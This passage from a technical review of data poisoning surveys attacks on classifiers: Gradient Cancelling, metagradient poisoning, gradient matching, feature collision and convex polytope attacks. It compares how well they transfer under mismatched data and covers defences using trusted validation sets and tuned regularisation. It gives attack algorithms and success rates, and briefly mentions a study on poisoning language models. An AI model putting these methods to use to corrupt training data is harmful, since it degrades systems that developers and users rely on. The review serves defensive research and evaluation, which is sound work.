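Their attack, Gradient Cancelling, extends the KKT attack from linear models to neural networks. The attacker gets the target parameters by editing those of a cleanly trained model until it performs badly. At the target, let g_train be the average gradient of the loss on the clean training points and g_p the average on the poison points, and let ε be the poisoning fraction. The attacker adjusts the poison to

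minimise ½ · ‖g_train + ε · g_p‖².

If this reaches zero, a model that arrives at the target during training is not pushed away from it. Because the target stays fixed, the attacker can search without retraining the model or solving a linear system with the Hessian.

The search for poison uses the clean training set but no validation set. Data that represent the deployment distribution matter only when the attacker chooses the target. An attacker who chose the target using unrepresentative data could cancel the gradient perfectly and still fail to harm the model's performance in deployment.

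#### Targets that poison cannot reach

Some targets require a minimum amount of poison to cancel the gradient. The reason can be seen in logistic regression. Let r be the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the target parameters are multiplied by a number slightly above 1. If the target makes confident mistakes on the clean data, r is positive, so the clean data pull the parameters towards smaller values.

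The poison has to pull equally hard towards larger values. Let t be the target model's score for a poison point, with a positive sign if the model classifies the point correctly. The point's pull is

t / (1 + eᵗ),

which never exceeds about 0.28. A point with a low score gives little pull because t is small, and a point with a very high score gives little because the model already fits it almost perfectly. The poisoning fraction must therefore be at least r/0.28, however extreme the poison. If r is 0.1, the attacker needs a fraction of about 36 per cent.

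Linear regression with a squared loss has no such threshold if the poison can take any value, because a single point can then produce a gradient of any size. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues derive a similar condition on the last layer. It is necessary but not sufficient, because the poison also has to cancel the gradients of the earlier layers.

#### Results with and without realistic poison

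The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points. TinyImageNet is a collection of 100,000 small training photographs.

| Victim's model | Direct edit of the parameters | Gradient Cancelling, 3% poison | Gradient Cancelling, 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 |
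| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 |

With 3 per cent poison, the drops were 2.5 to 9 times as large as those from total gradient descent ascent. The estimated thresholds for these targets were much higher, at poisoning fractions of 98 to 248 per cent, so the attacker did considerable damage without coming close to the target's parameters. When Lu and colleagues raised the fraction to the estimated threshold, the damage came within 2 points of that from the direct edit for every model.

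Much of the damage from the MNIST attacks in the table required pixel values outside the range of real images, which a victim could easily detect. Clipping the poison to the normal range reduced the drop from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. A filter called Sever, which removes points with outlying gradients, reduced the damage from the unclipped attack by similar amounts.

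### Metagradient descent

The strongest result with valid images comes from the attack of Engstrom and colleagues. Their attacker wants the victim's model to do badly on a fresh draw from the distribution P that produced the clean training set, and so tries to

maximise E[ℓ(θ(X′); x, y)], where (x, y) is drawn from P.

X′ is the poisoned training set, θ(X′) is the model trained on it, and E is the average over P. The attacker estimates this average on the validation set. The objective assumes that the training and deployment distributions are the same, which is true here because CIFAR-10 is split at random into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

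The attacker replaces 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5 per cent, instead of adding new ones. The search starts from the original 1,000 images and repeats the same steps:

1. Train a new model from a random start on the current training set, in a new random order.
2. Compute the loss on a random batch of validation images, and differentiate it through the entire training run to get its derivative with respect to every poison pixel.
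3. Move each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the valid range.

The attacker may also change the labels, as long as each remains a valid set of class probabilities. Engstrom and colleagues call the derivative a metagradient. It is the hypergradient of a real training run and does not assume that training has reached an optimum. They save memory by storing only a few checkpoints and rerunning parts of training to recover the steps in between.

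Accuracy on the test images fell from 92.4 to 78 per cent, so the error rate almost tripled. The poisoned deep network was therefore less accurate than a single-layer network trained on the unmodified data, which reaches 83 per cent. Each round of the attack trains a new model from a new random start, so the attacker does not need to predict the victim's initial parameters or the order of the data.

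In the same experiment, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, compared with the 13.7 points originally reported on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gap to their requirement that the poison consist of valid images. This is plausible but may not be the full explanation. On MNIST, clipping removed between 39 and 51 per cent of the damage, whereas here more than 90 per cent disappeared. This experiment also differs from the original CIFAR-10 one in the network, the training procedure and the amount of poison, and Gradient Cancelling left the labels unchanged in the original tests.

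The result also comes from one dataset and one small network, ResNet-9, with no filter on the training data. A prominent October 2025 poisoning study of language models by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute did not use this kind of optimisation. It used fixed poison documents and had no validation objective.

#### Metasmoothness

The attack would not have worked on an ordinary training procedure. When Engstrom and colleagues first computed metagradients for standard training, many of the values were infinite and the rest were of little use. Training takes many steps, and a tiny change to one image can change the course of the later ones. The derivative is then correct for an infinitesimal change but almost useless for predicting the effect of a change large enough to matter.

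Gradient methods need a derivative that changes slowly. If moving the poison by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance, a gradient step of size 1/β is certain to improve the objective, so a large β forces the attacker to take tiny steps. Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if its result responds this gradually to changes in the data.

They measure this by training three models: one on the original data, one on data shifted a small distance h in a random direction, and one on data shifted by 2h in the same direction. They check whether each parameter moved the same way from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and the score is an average that gives more weight to parameters that moved further. A score near 1 means that a derivative computed at one point remains a good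 guide a short distance away. The learner that estimates a mean scores 1, because equal shifts of the poison move the estimate by equal amounts.

To find a smooth procedure, they tried a fixed list of changes to the network and its training and kept the combination with the best score. It helped to widen the layers, scale down the network's final output, and move the normalisation layers, which keep signals within a standard range, in front of the non-linear functions. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the most accurate ones. The attacker could also raise the validation loss further with smoother versions, which is the main evidence that the score measures something useful.

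A real victim has no reason to adopt a training procedure that makes an attack easier. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added the finished poison to the training set of a corresponding standard network. Accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent, a drop of 10.2 points compared with 14.4 for the smooth version. About 70 per cent of the damage carried over, so the poison can work on a victim's model that is not smooth, although the attacker needs a smooth model to find it. The test covers only a related network trained on the same data, so it does not show how well the poison would transfer to a different architecture.

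### Why some datasets are harder to poison

Even with matching data and a fixed poisoning fraction, the damage depends on the dataset. Lu and colleagues noticed in 2022 that CIFAR-10 was easier to poison than MNIST. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied this dependence for linear classifiers, which are simple enough to analyse theoretically. They ran four leading attacks with 3 per cent poison on two-class datasets and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. The four attacks usually did about equally well on a given dataset, which suggests that the differences between datasets do not come from the solvers.

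Three properties account for most of the variation. A linear classifier gives each example a score, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. *Separation* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. *Size* is the range of scores that the permitted poison points can have. The table shows the results for a support vector machine. Adult contains census records for predicting income, and Dogfish contains images of dogs and fish.

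| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

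The same amount of poison raised the error by 2.4 points on one dataset and 33.1 on another. A weak result on a new dataset is therefore poor evidence that a mismatch between the attacker's data and the victim's weakened the attack. To isolate the effect of a mismatch, an experimenter has to keep the victim's data fixed and change only the attacker's.

Clean error does not predict vulnerability to poisoning. Removing the 3 per cent of Enron emails closest to the classifier's boundary reduced the clean error almost to zero, yet the attack was as damaging as before. Adult has by far the highest clean error but is among the hardest datasets to poison. However, Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios in the table, including Adult's, only from examples that the clean model classifies correctly. When all examples are included, Adult's ratios track its total error after poisoning but not the rise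 in error.

The theory explains why these properties should matter. Suya and colleagues work out the exact best attack for one-dimensional data in which each class follows a normal distribution. The attacker needs to place poison only at the two ends of the permitted range, labelling each point as the class from the other end. Depending on the range and the amount of poison, this either shifts the classifier's boundary or reverses its predictions.

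If the class means are four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3 per cent, and shifting the boundary by one standard deviation raises it by about 6 percentage points. If the means are only two standard deviations apart, the same shift raises the error by about 10 percentage points, because more examples lie near the boundary. Reversing the classifier would raise an error of 2.3 per cent to 97.7 per cent. But this is harder when the classes are well separated, because a reversed classifier then has a very high loss on the clean data. A wider permitted range makes a reversal more likely.

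For general data, Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit in place of an exact answer. The error after the best attack is at most

(loss of the clean model on clean data) + ε · (loss on a point misclassified by the full size of the permitted range).

This is the saddle-point limit evaluated at the clean model. Good separation and low spread keep the first term small, and a small permitted range keeps the second term small. Suppose the clean loss is 0.05 and the poisoning fraction is 3 per cent. If the worst permitted point has a loss of 3, the error cannot exceed 14 per cent. If that point has a loss of 30, the limit rises to 95 per cent and guarantees almost nothing.

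Suya and colleagues describe their experimental results as a correlation, but two of their tests point towards a cause. On MNIST ones and sevens, when they gradually changed one property and held the other fixed, the vulnerability also changed gradually. On Enron, they added filters that remove emails far from the rest of their class, which shrank the permitted range and raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11. The error after poisoning then fell from 34.8 to 28.8 per cent. The improvement is modest for such a large change in the ratio, perhaps because the filters left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18.

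## Experiments in which the attacker's data do not match

The direct test of how much an indiscriminate bilevel attack depends on the attacker's validation set would be to change only that set, and none of the studies below does this. They vary the attacker's stand-in model, the surrogate data, the photographs in a targeted attack, or the data used to pre-train a network. Several also use a heuristic instead of solving the bilevel problem, so their results are only indirect evidence about bilevel attacks.

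### Surrogate data from the same source

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studies when poison designed for a stand-in model also damages the victim's model. Its poisoning attacks are bilevel and follow the hypergradient of the validation loss.

They derive how much of an attack's effect carries over in a single small step. Suppose the attacker may move a poison point by a distance r. Let h be the hypergradient for the victim's real model and ĥ the hypergradient for the stand-in model. The attacker follows ĥ, which to first order raises the victim's validation loss by

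r · (ĥᵀh) / ‖ĥ‖ = r · ‖h‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between ĥ and h. An attacker who could see the victim's model would follow h and raise the loss by r · ‖h‖. The stand-in attack therefore achieves a share cos φ of the full effect, which is 87 per cent at 30 degrees, 50 per cent at 60 degrees and nothing at 90.

The length of h limits what any attacker can achieve, whatever stand-in model they use. Strong regularisation tends to shorten h, and in the white-box tests the poison did less damage to strongly regularised victims than to weakly regularised ones with the same learning algorithm. Koh and colleagues found roughly the opposite when a filter screened the training data, but they kept the poison fixed, whereas Demontis and colleagues designed new poison for each victim.

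Chance also affects the result, because two surrogate samples from the same distribution produce slightly different stand-in models. If the validation loss varies a lot between such models, the attacker may find a local maximum that does not exist for the victim's model.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten eights and nines from MNIST, with 500 training images, 1,000 validation images and 1,000 test images. The attacker added up to 125 poison images, a poisoning fraction of 25 per cent. The stand-in models were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which fit the labels by penalised least squares. Each was trained with weak and with strong regularisation. The victims also included neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

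Poison generally transferred best when the stand-in model was about as strongly regularised as the victim's. The angle between the hypergradients correlated with the share of the damage that transferred, as the formula predicts. Variation between surrogate samples mattered less. In a few cases, poison from a stand-in model did more damage than poison designed for the victim's model, probably because the search found a better local solution on a smoother model.

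Random forests were quite robust, and so were neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd training points without changing their other predictions. A second experiment, on photographs of faces with 300 images in each set, confirmed the main results. It showed no clear difference between weakly and strongly regularised stand-in models, possibly because the sets were so small.

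In each experiment, all the images came from random splits of one dataset. The results therefore show what happens when the attacker picks the wrong learner, but provide little evidence about what happens when the attacker's data are unrepresentative. The formula applies to both cases, since unrepresentative surrogate data would also turn ĥ away from h, but the experiments don't indicate how large the angle between them would be.

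The attack in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* relies even more heavily on surrogate data that match the victim's. The attacker sees the victim's parameters at every training step, but not the examples in use, and can add fresh poison each time. The attacker uses the surrogate data to estimate the gradient that the clean examples will produce, then chooses a gradient that would stall or reverse the training and searches for images whose gradient is close to it.

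In the most damaging cases, 1 per cent poisoned data reduced a neural network to random guessing. The attack is a heuristic that optimises one step ahead, and it needs far more access than planting data once.

### Surrogate data from another source

*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* includes a test in which the surrogate data come from a different source. The attacker wants to expose private information rather than cause errors, so the poison makes the model more vulnerable to membership inference. In membership inference, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training set. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, for instance, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

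The version of the attack in this test uses no optimisation. The attacker takes images of one class, such as airplanes, gives each a random wrong label and adds them to the victim's data. To fit both these images and the correctly labelled airplanes, the network has to memorise individual pictures. It then behaves differently on airplanes it trained on than on airplanes that were not in its training data.

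The study measures exposure by AUC, the probability that a random training image gets a higher membership score than a random image from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The victims trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 10,000 clean images, and the attacker added about 1,000 poison images, a poisoning fraction of 10 per cent. In the matched case, the poison came from a separate part of CIFAR-10. In the mismatched case, it came from the same class in STL-10, another photograph collection with similar categories. The table shows the rise in AUC for five pre-trained networks.

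| Victim's network | CIFAR-10 poison, average over ten classes | STL-10 poison, airplanes | STL-10 poison, cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.251 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.202 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| VGG16 | 0.280 | 0.057 | −0.009 |
| ResNet50 | 0.333 | 0.019 | −0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.314 | 0.019 | 0.000 |

On average, the AUC rose by 0.28 with matching data, but with STL-10 it rose by only 0.04 for airplanes and 0.02 for cats. These averages cover different classes, so the comparison is rough. A closer comparison is airplanes with InceptionV3, where CIFAR-10 poison raised the AUC by 0.23 and STL-10 poison raised it by 0.07.

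A stricter measure of exposure is the share of training images an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of other images. With matching data, this share rose from about 1 per cent to between 3 and 7 per cent. With STL-10 poison, it changed by less than 1 percentage point and sometimes fell.

The classifiers' overall test accuracy also fell less with STL-10 poison, by at most 1.6 points, compared with about 3 points with CIFAR-10 poison. This drop is the study's closest measure of ordinary poisoning damage, although the attacker was trying to keep that damage low.

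One likely reason for the weaker attack is that the network could tell the two sources apart. The CIFAR-10 images were blurrier because the study had enlarged them from 32 pixels wide to 96, the original width of STL-10 images. A network could therefore learn the wrong labels for sharp airplanes while treating blurry ones as before, and would depend less on memorising the clean images. The experiment did not test this explanation.

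An optimised attack might lose more of its effect than this one did if the optimiser exploited details that exist only in the surrogate data, or less if it found poison that affects both kinds of image. The study did not try a bilevel attack on surrogate data. One reason it gives for avoiding the bilevel problem is that the attacker lacks access to the clean training set.

### One photograph of the target

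In most targeted attacks on image classifiers, the attacker's validation set is a single photograph x_t. The attacker chooses a wrong label y_adv and tries to

minimise ℓ(θ*; x_t, y_adv) over the choice of poison,

where θ* comes from training on the poisoned data as before. Researchers usually test the attack on the same photograph, so the validation and deployment data are identical. This is too generous to an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a real car, because the camera will never take exactly the same picture.

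MetaPoison, a 2020 attack, works on this bilevel problem directly by simulating a few training steps and differentiating through them. It does this for several networks at different stages of training, so the poison does not depend on one set of parameters.

Gradient matching, the method behind the Witches' Brew attack mentioned earlier, is a cheaper heuristic. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a photograph of a car as a frog. The poison consists of real frog images, correctly labelled, with small changes to their pixels. The attacker adjusts these changes until the average gradient of the poison points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the car photograph with the label "frog":

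∇L(θ; D_p) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ; x_t, y_adv).

Each training step that fits the victim's network to the poisoned frogs also makes it more likely to classify the car as a frog. The attacker does not have to invert the Hessian or differentiate through training. The method needs the two gradients to agree throughout training, but the attacker can match them only at the parameters of one or a few networks trained in advance.

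Two older heuristics work with features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before its last layer assigns a label. In feature collision, the attacker alters a frog image until its features nearly match the car's. The victim's last layer learns to label that region of feature space "frog", so it labels the car "frog" too. In the convex polytope attack, the attacker instead surrounds the car's features with those of several poison images.

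Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested how much these two attacks depend on the exact photograph of the target in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). They could not take new pictures of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they flipped each target image horizontally after the attacker had designed the poison. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts, with standard errors between 2.6 and 4.9 percentage points.

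| Attack | Original photograph | Flipped photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 40% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues regard this as an optimistic estimate of how well the attacks would work against a real object, since a new photograph would normally differ from the original in more ways than a mirror image does. That is plausible, but the victim networks in these tests were trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. Training on flipped images makes a network's features for an image and its mirror image more similar, so the drop might be smaller with augmentation, although augmentation also weakened both attacks on the original photographs.

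The gap between the two attacks may reflect the size of the region each one affects. Feature collision concentrates its poison on one point in feature space, so a flipped image can easily land outside the affected region. The convex polytope attack covers a larger region. However, the experiment used different networks and amounts of poison for the two attacks, so it is not a controlled comparison.

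### Photographs from several angles

In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used real changes of viewpoint. They took their targets from a dataset of 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times as it turned through a full circle. The victim model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains none of these photographs.

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the attacker had one photograph of a car and used gradient matching to design the poison. The researchers then tested the victim's model on photographs taken from all around the car. The attack worked well only on viewpoints close to that of the attacker's photograph.

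This is unusually clear evidence about the match between validation and deployment data, because for each starting photograph only the test photographs change, while the poison and the victim's training stay the same. It fits the first-order theory, in which damage carries over when the attacker's examples and the deployment examples have similar gradients. However, it concerns a heuristic attack on a single object. An indiscriminate attacker averages over thousands of examples, which may differ less drastically from the deployment data.

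In the main experiments, the attacker had ten photographs from different angles, and Chen and colleagues measured success only on the photographs the attacker did not have. The attacker altered 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. The table compares ordinary gradient matching with a new version that also matches the length of the gradient. The last row shows results for 100 categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 0.5 per cent of the training images altered by at most 8 levels per pixel.

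| Victim's network and data | Matching direction only | Matching direction and length |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 30.4% | 76.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-18, part of ImageNet | 48.4% | 56.2% |

Without poison, the networks gave the attacker's label to at most about 1 per cent of the photographs. Ten views were therefore enough for a high success rate on views the attacker had never seen. The ten views came from different angles, so many of the test photographs probably lay between two of them. The attack would be harder with ten pictures of only the front of a car.

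#### Why the length of the gradient helps

The poison images have correct labels, so the network already fits them fairly well and their gradients are small, whereas the target photographs have the wrong label and large gradients. If the attacker matches only the direction of the gradients, the poison may push the network the intended way but too weakly to overcome the clean data.

Chen and colleagues prove a result for a single small training step. Let g be the average gradient of the known photographs with the attacker's label, and let c be the cosine of the angle between g and the poison's gradient. Lengthening the poison's gradient in the same direction makes the attacker's label more likely for any photograph whose own gradient differs from g by less than

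c · ‖g‖.

If c is 0.8, the difference can be up to 80 per cent of the length of g. This allows considerable variation between photographs, which helps explain why stronger poison generalises better. The attacker cannot check the condition for photographs they do not have, and the result covers only one training step.

#### More pictures, and pictures of other things

Success rose as the attacker obtained more views, but ordinary gradient matching succeeded less often when the attacker applied data augmentation to the target photographs already available while designing the poison. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker then wastes part of the poison's effect on variations that never occur with the real object. An attacker with a narrow validation set may therefore be unable to widen it with the usual flips and crops.

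They also photographed five household objects, including a cup and a laptop, from different angles in two settings. When the attacker had 20 photographs of each object, the attack succeeded on 54.9 per cent of the remaining photographs, compared with none without poison. The attacker's photographs included both settings, so this experiment does not test the attack on backgrounds or lighting new to the attacker.

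Another test replaced the car with a species of bird. The attacker had 20 photographs of the species and wanted the network to misclassify other photographs of it, which would normally show different individual birds. With ResNet-18, the new method succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time and ordinary gradient matching 59.9 per cent. Both rates are lower than for the cars, even though the attacker had twice as many photographs. The attack on birds was also more sensitive to the amount of poison, so a large poisoning fraction may partly hide how much a poor validation set weakens an attack.

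#### Errors about the victim's training

In the same experiments, wrong guesses about the victim's training procedure reduced the attack's success as much as many of the data mismatches did. The new method succeeded 79.4 per cent of the time when neither side used data augmentation, but only 33.6 per cent of the time when the attacker wrongly assumed that the victim used it.

Guessing the wrong network could be worse. Poison designed on ResNet-18 succeeded only 17.2 per cent of the time against VGG11, compared with 84.4 per cent for poison designed on VGG11. But poison designed on VGG11 succeeded 80.2 per cent of the time against ResNet-18.

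### Some targets are easier than others

Changing the photograph can also change how hard the target is to attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this variation for an attacker who has the exact target image. They used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to make the model misclassify each one as each of the other nine classes. With 1 per cent of the training images altered, the average success rate was 78.9 per cent. The attack worked in all eight trials in 59 per cent of the 900 cases, and less than 40 per cent of the time in 17 per cent of them.

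A score computed from clean training alone is meant to predict how hard an image is to poison. It is the share of correct predictions for the image, averaged over all stages of training and 100 random starts. An image that the network classifies correctly from early on, whatever the random start, should be hard to poison. For images of planes, the attack succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time on the 50 with the highest scores and 93.8 per cent on the 50 with the lowest.

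Part of this gap is trivial, because the network often misclassifies low-scoring images even without poison. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label. The score also predicts success much less well for typical images than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.14. On TinyImageNet, the score did not reliably predict success.

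These differences are harder to see when the attacker poisons more of the training data. For photographs of dogs, Xu and colleagues found success rates of 96 per cent on hard targets and 99 per cent on easy ones when the attacker altered 1 per cent of the training images. At 0.1 per cent, the rates were 26 and 66 per cent. A study of mismatched data could likewise find almost no effect because the attacker altered so many images.

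None of these tests involves a mismatch, but they affect how far we can trust the experiments with new photographs. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over 100 randomly chosen targets, so a few easy or hard images are unlikely to explain their result. Chen and colleagues used only five cars in their ImageNet experiments and five objects in their household experiment, so those success rates could be quite different for another selection.

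### Pre-training on a different kind of image

The remaining mismatch, between the clean training set and the deployment data, matters most to a saddle-point attacker, but none of the studies here tests it. The closest experiment changes the data from which the victim's network learned its features, while the training, validation and test data for the final task all come from CIFAR-10.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) report the experiment in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. Their group includes the designers of total gradient descent ascent and Gradient Cancelling. The victim takes a network that has learned general features from unlabelled images, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer on labelled CIFAR-10 images, including the poison. The attacker knows the network and the clean training set, and wants to raise the error on all CIFAR-10 test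 images.

The clean accuracy was 89.7 per cent when the network had also learned its features from CIFAR-10, and 93.0 per cent when it had learned them from ImageNet.

Lu and colleagues compared several attacks, of which only total gradient descent ascent is truly bilevel. Gradient Cancelling aims to give the last layer a chosen set of damaging parameters. Feature matching, a new heuristic, finds harmful features and then searches for images that have those features but still resemble real training images. The table shows the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, at a poisoning fraction of 3 per cent.

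| Attack | CIFAR-10 features | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Total gradient descent ascent, realistic images | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Total gradient descent ascent, any images | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Gradient Cancelling, realistic images | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Gradient Cancelling, any images | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Feature matching, strict limit on changes | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, looser limit on changes | 12.4 | 33.5 |

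Every attack did more damage when the features came from ImageNet, by only about 1 point for the bilevel attack but by 15 to 21 points for feature matching. Some of the extra damage from feature matching came from less realistic poison. With ImageNet features, about 10 per cent of its poison images had abnormally large pixel values, whereas with CIFAR-10 features the values stayed roughly within the normal range. A simple filter might remove the abnormal images.

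The two networks also differed in more than their pre-training data. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, and the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18 with 512, so the last layer had about four times as many parameters for the poison to influence with the ImageNet network. The networks were trained by different methods, and the victim enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels across for the ImageNet network. Any of these differences could have made the attack easier.

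Schwarzschild and colleagues made a similar change with the two feature-based attacks, replacing networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. The success rate of the convex polytope attack, which had already used a ResNet-18, rose from 88 to 100 per cent. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92 to 16 per cent, but switching to a ResNet-18 probably caused most of the fall, since the attack succeeded only 4 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10.

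## When the defender holds trusted validation data

An attacker needs clean data to measure the damage that poison does, and a defender can use the same kind of data to limit that damage. The defender might have a small trusted set of examples from verified sources, and can use it to choose training settings and to detect when the model performs worse than it should. Both uses depend on how well the set represents the deployment distribution.

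### Tuning the penalty during an attack

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the strength of the penalty on large parameters. With the common L2 penalty, the victim minimises

L(θ; D_train ∪ D_p) + ½ · e^λ · ‖θ‖².

A larger λ pulls the parameters harder towards zero. Developers usually choose λ on a validation set.

Most poisoning attacks treat λ as a constant. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, the victim instead tunes λ on the trusted set. The attacker knows this set and uses it as the attacker's validation set, which is a worst case for the victim. The outer problem becomes a minimax problem:

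minimise over λ, and maximise over D_p, the loss L(θ*; D_val),

where θ* minimises the penalised training loss above. Unlike in the saddle-point reduction, the attacker competes with λ over the validation loss, and the parameters still come from a separate training problem.

To solve this problem, the attacker differentiates through a limited number of training steps, which gives one hypergradient for the poison and one for λ. The attacker then updates the poison to raise the validation loss and λ to lower it, and restarts training.

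In the formula, the victim commits to λ before the attacker responds. A real victim can tune λ after the poison has arrived, which can only lower the victim's loss or leave it the same. An exact solution would therefore not underestimate a real victim's loss.

### Why a fixed penalty gives the wrong picture

To see what tuning changes in the learner that estimates a mean, suppose that its 96 clean training points, the trusted set and the deployment data now all have a mean of 1. The attacker again adds four points between −10 and 10. With a penalty of ½κθ², where κ cannot be negative, the estimate is the training mean divided by 1 + κ. The table shows how far the deployment loss exceeds its lowest possible value.

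| Poison | No penalty | Fixed penalty, κ = 0.36 | Penalty tuned on the trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Four points at 10 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| Four points at −10 | 0.097 | 0.173 | 0.097 |

Poison at 10 would look harmful in a test with no penalty, although a victim who retunes the penalty can cancel its effect completely. The same poison would look harmless in a test with the fixed penalty, but a victim who uses that penalty has a worse model when nobody attacks. Tuning the penalty does not help against poison at −10, because a penalty can only shrink the estimate.

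*Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* kept the penalty strength λ constant and found linear classifiers very vulnerable with every type of penalty it tried. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, call this conclusion too pessimistic, because a λ that suits clean data is often too small for poisoned data, and a victim who retunes would choose a larger one. They advise organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust their hyperparameters regularly.

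Retuning needs data that the attacker has not altered. In cross-validation, for example, a developer repeatedly splits one dataset into training and validation parts. If that dataset contains poison, so do the validation parts, and the comparison between values of λ is unreliable.

### Experiments with fixed and tuned penalties

The 2020 experiments used three two-class problems: zeros and eights from MNIST, T-shirts and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and dogs and fish from ImageNet. Each had 512 training points and 171 trusted points. The attacker replaced up to 85 training points (16.6 per cent) instead of adding new ones.

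On the dogs and fish data, the error of a small neural network with almost no penalty rose to 12 per cent at the highest level of poisoning. With tuned penalties, the error rose moderately and levelled off once the attacker had replaced about 10 per cent of the data. A large fixed penalty also kept the error stable, but gave a higher error than the tuned penalties when there was no poison.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, extended the comparison to 5,000 training points and replaced up to 35 per cent of them. The trusted sets had 500 points for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for logistic regression, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

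| How the victim sets the penalty | Test error without poison | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Rises a lot |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises a lot |
| Fixed at a large value | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Tuned on the trusted set | Low | Rises moderately |

The tuned λ grew with the amount of poison and then levelled off. An L1 penalty, which uses the absolute sizes of the parameters instead of their squares, protected the victim about as well as L2. Tuning helped neural networks more than logistic regression, probably because a network's greater flexibility gives the attacker more ways to move the decision boundary. When each layer had its own penalty, the penalties on the later layers grew fastest, which suggests the poison mainly affected those layers. Using separate penalties did not lower the test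 error any more than using a single penalty.

A larger trusted set did not always help the victim, because the attacker used it too. Without a penalty, attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 did more damage when the set was larger, because the poison overfitted the set less. With tuned penalties, the victim did better with a smaller set on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but with a larger one on CIFAR-10. An attacker who could not see the trusted set would not gain from its size in this way, but the experiments did not test this.

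These are small models on two-class problems, and all the data for each problem came from random splits of one pool. The minimax problem may also be harder to solve than the attack on a fixed penalty, so part of the apparent protection could come from a weaker search.

### When more regularisation helps the attacker

These results need not contradict the finding of Koh and colleagues that stronger regularisation generally increased the error when a filter screened the training data, because whether a stronger penalty helps depends on what the poison does to the parameters. With the mean estimator, the fixed penalty removes the damage from poison at 10 but nearly doubles the damage from poison at −10.

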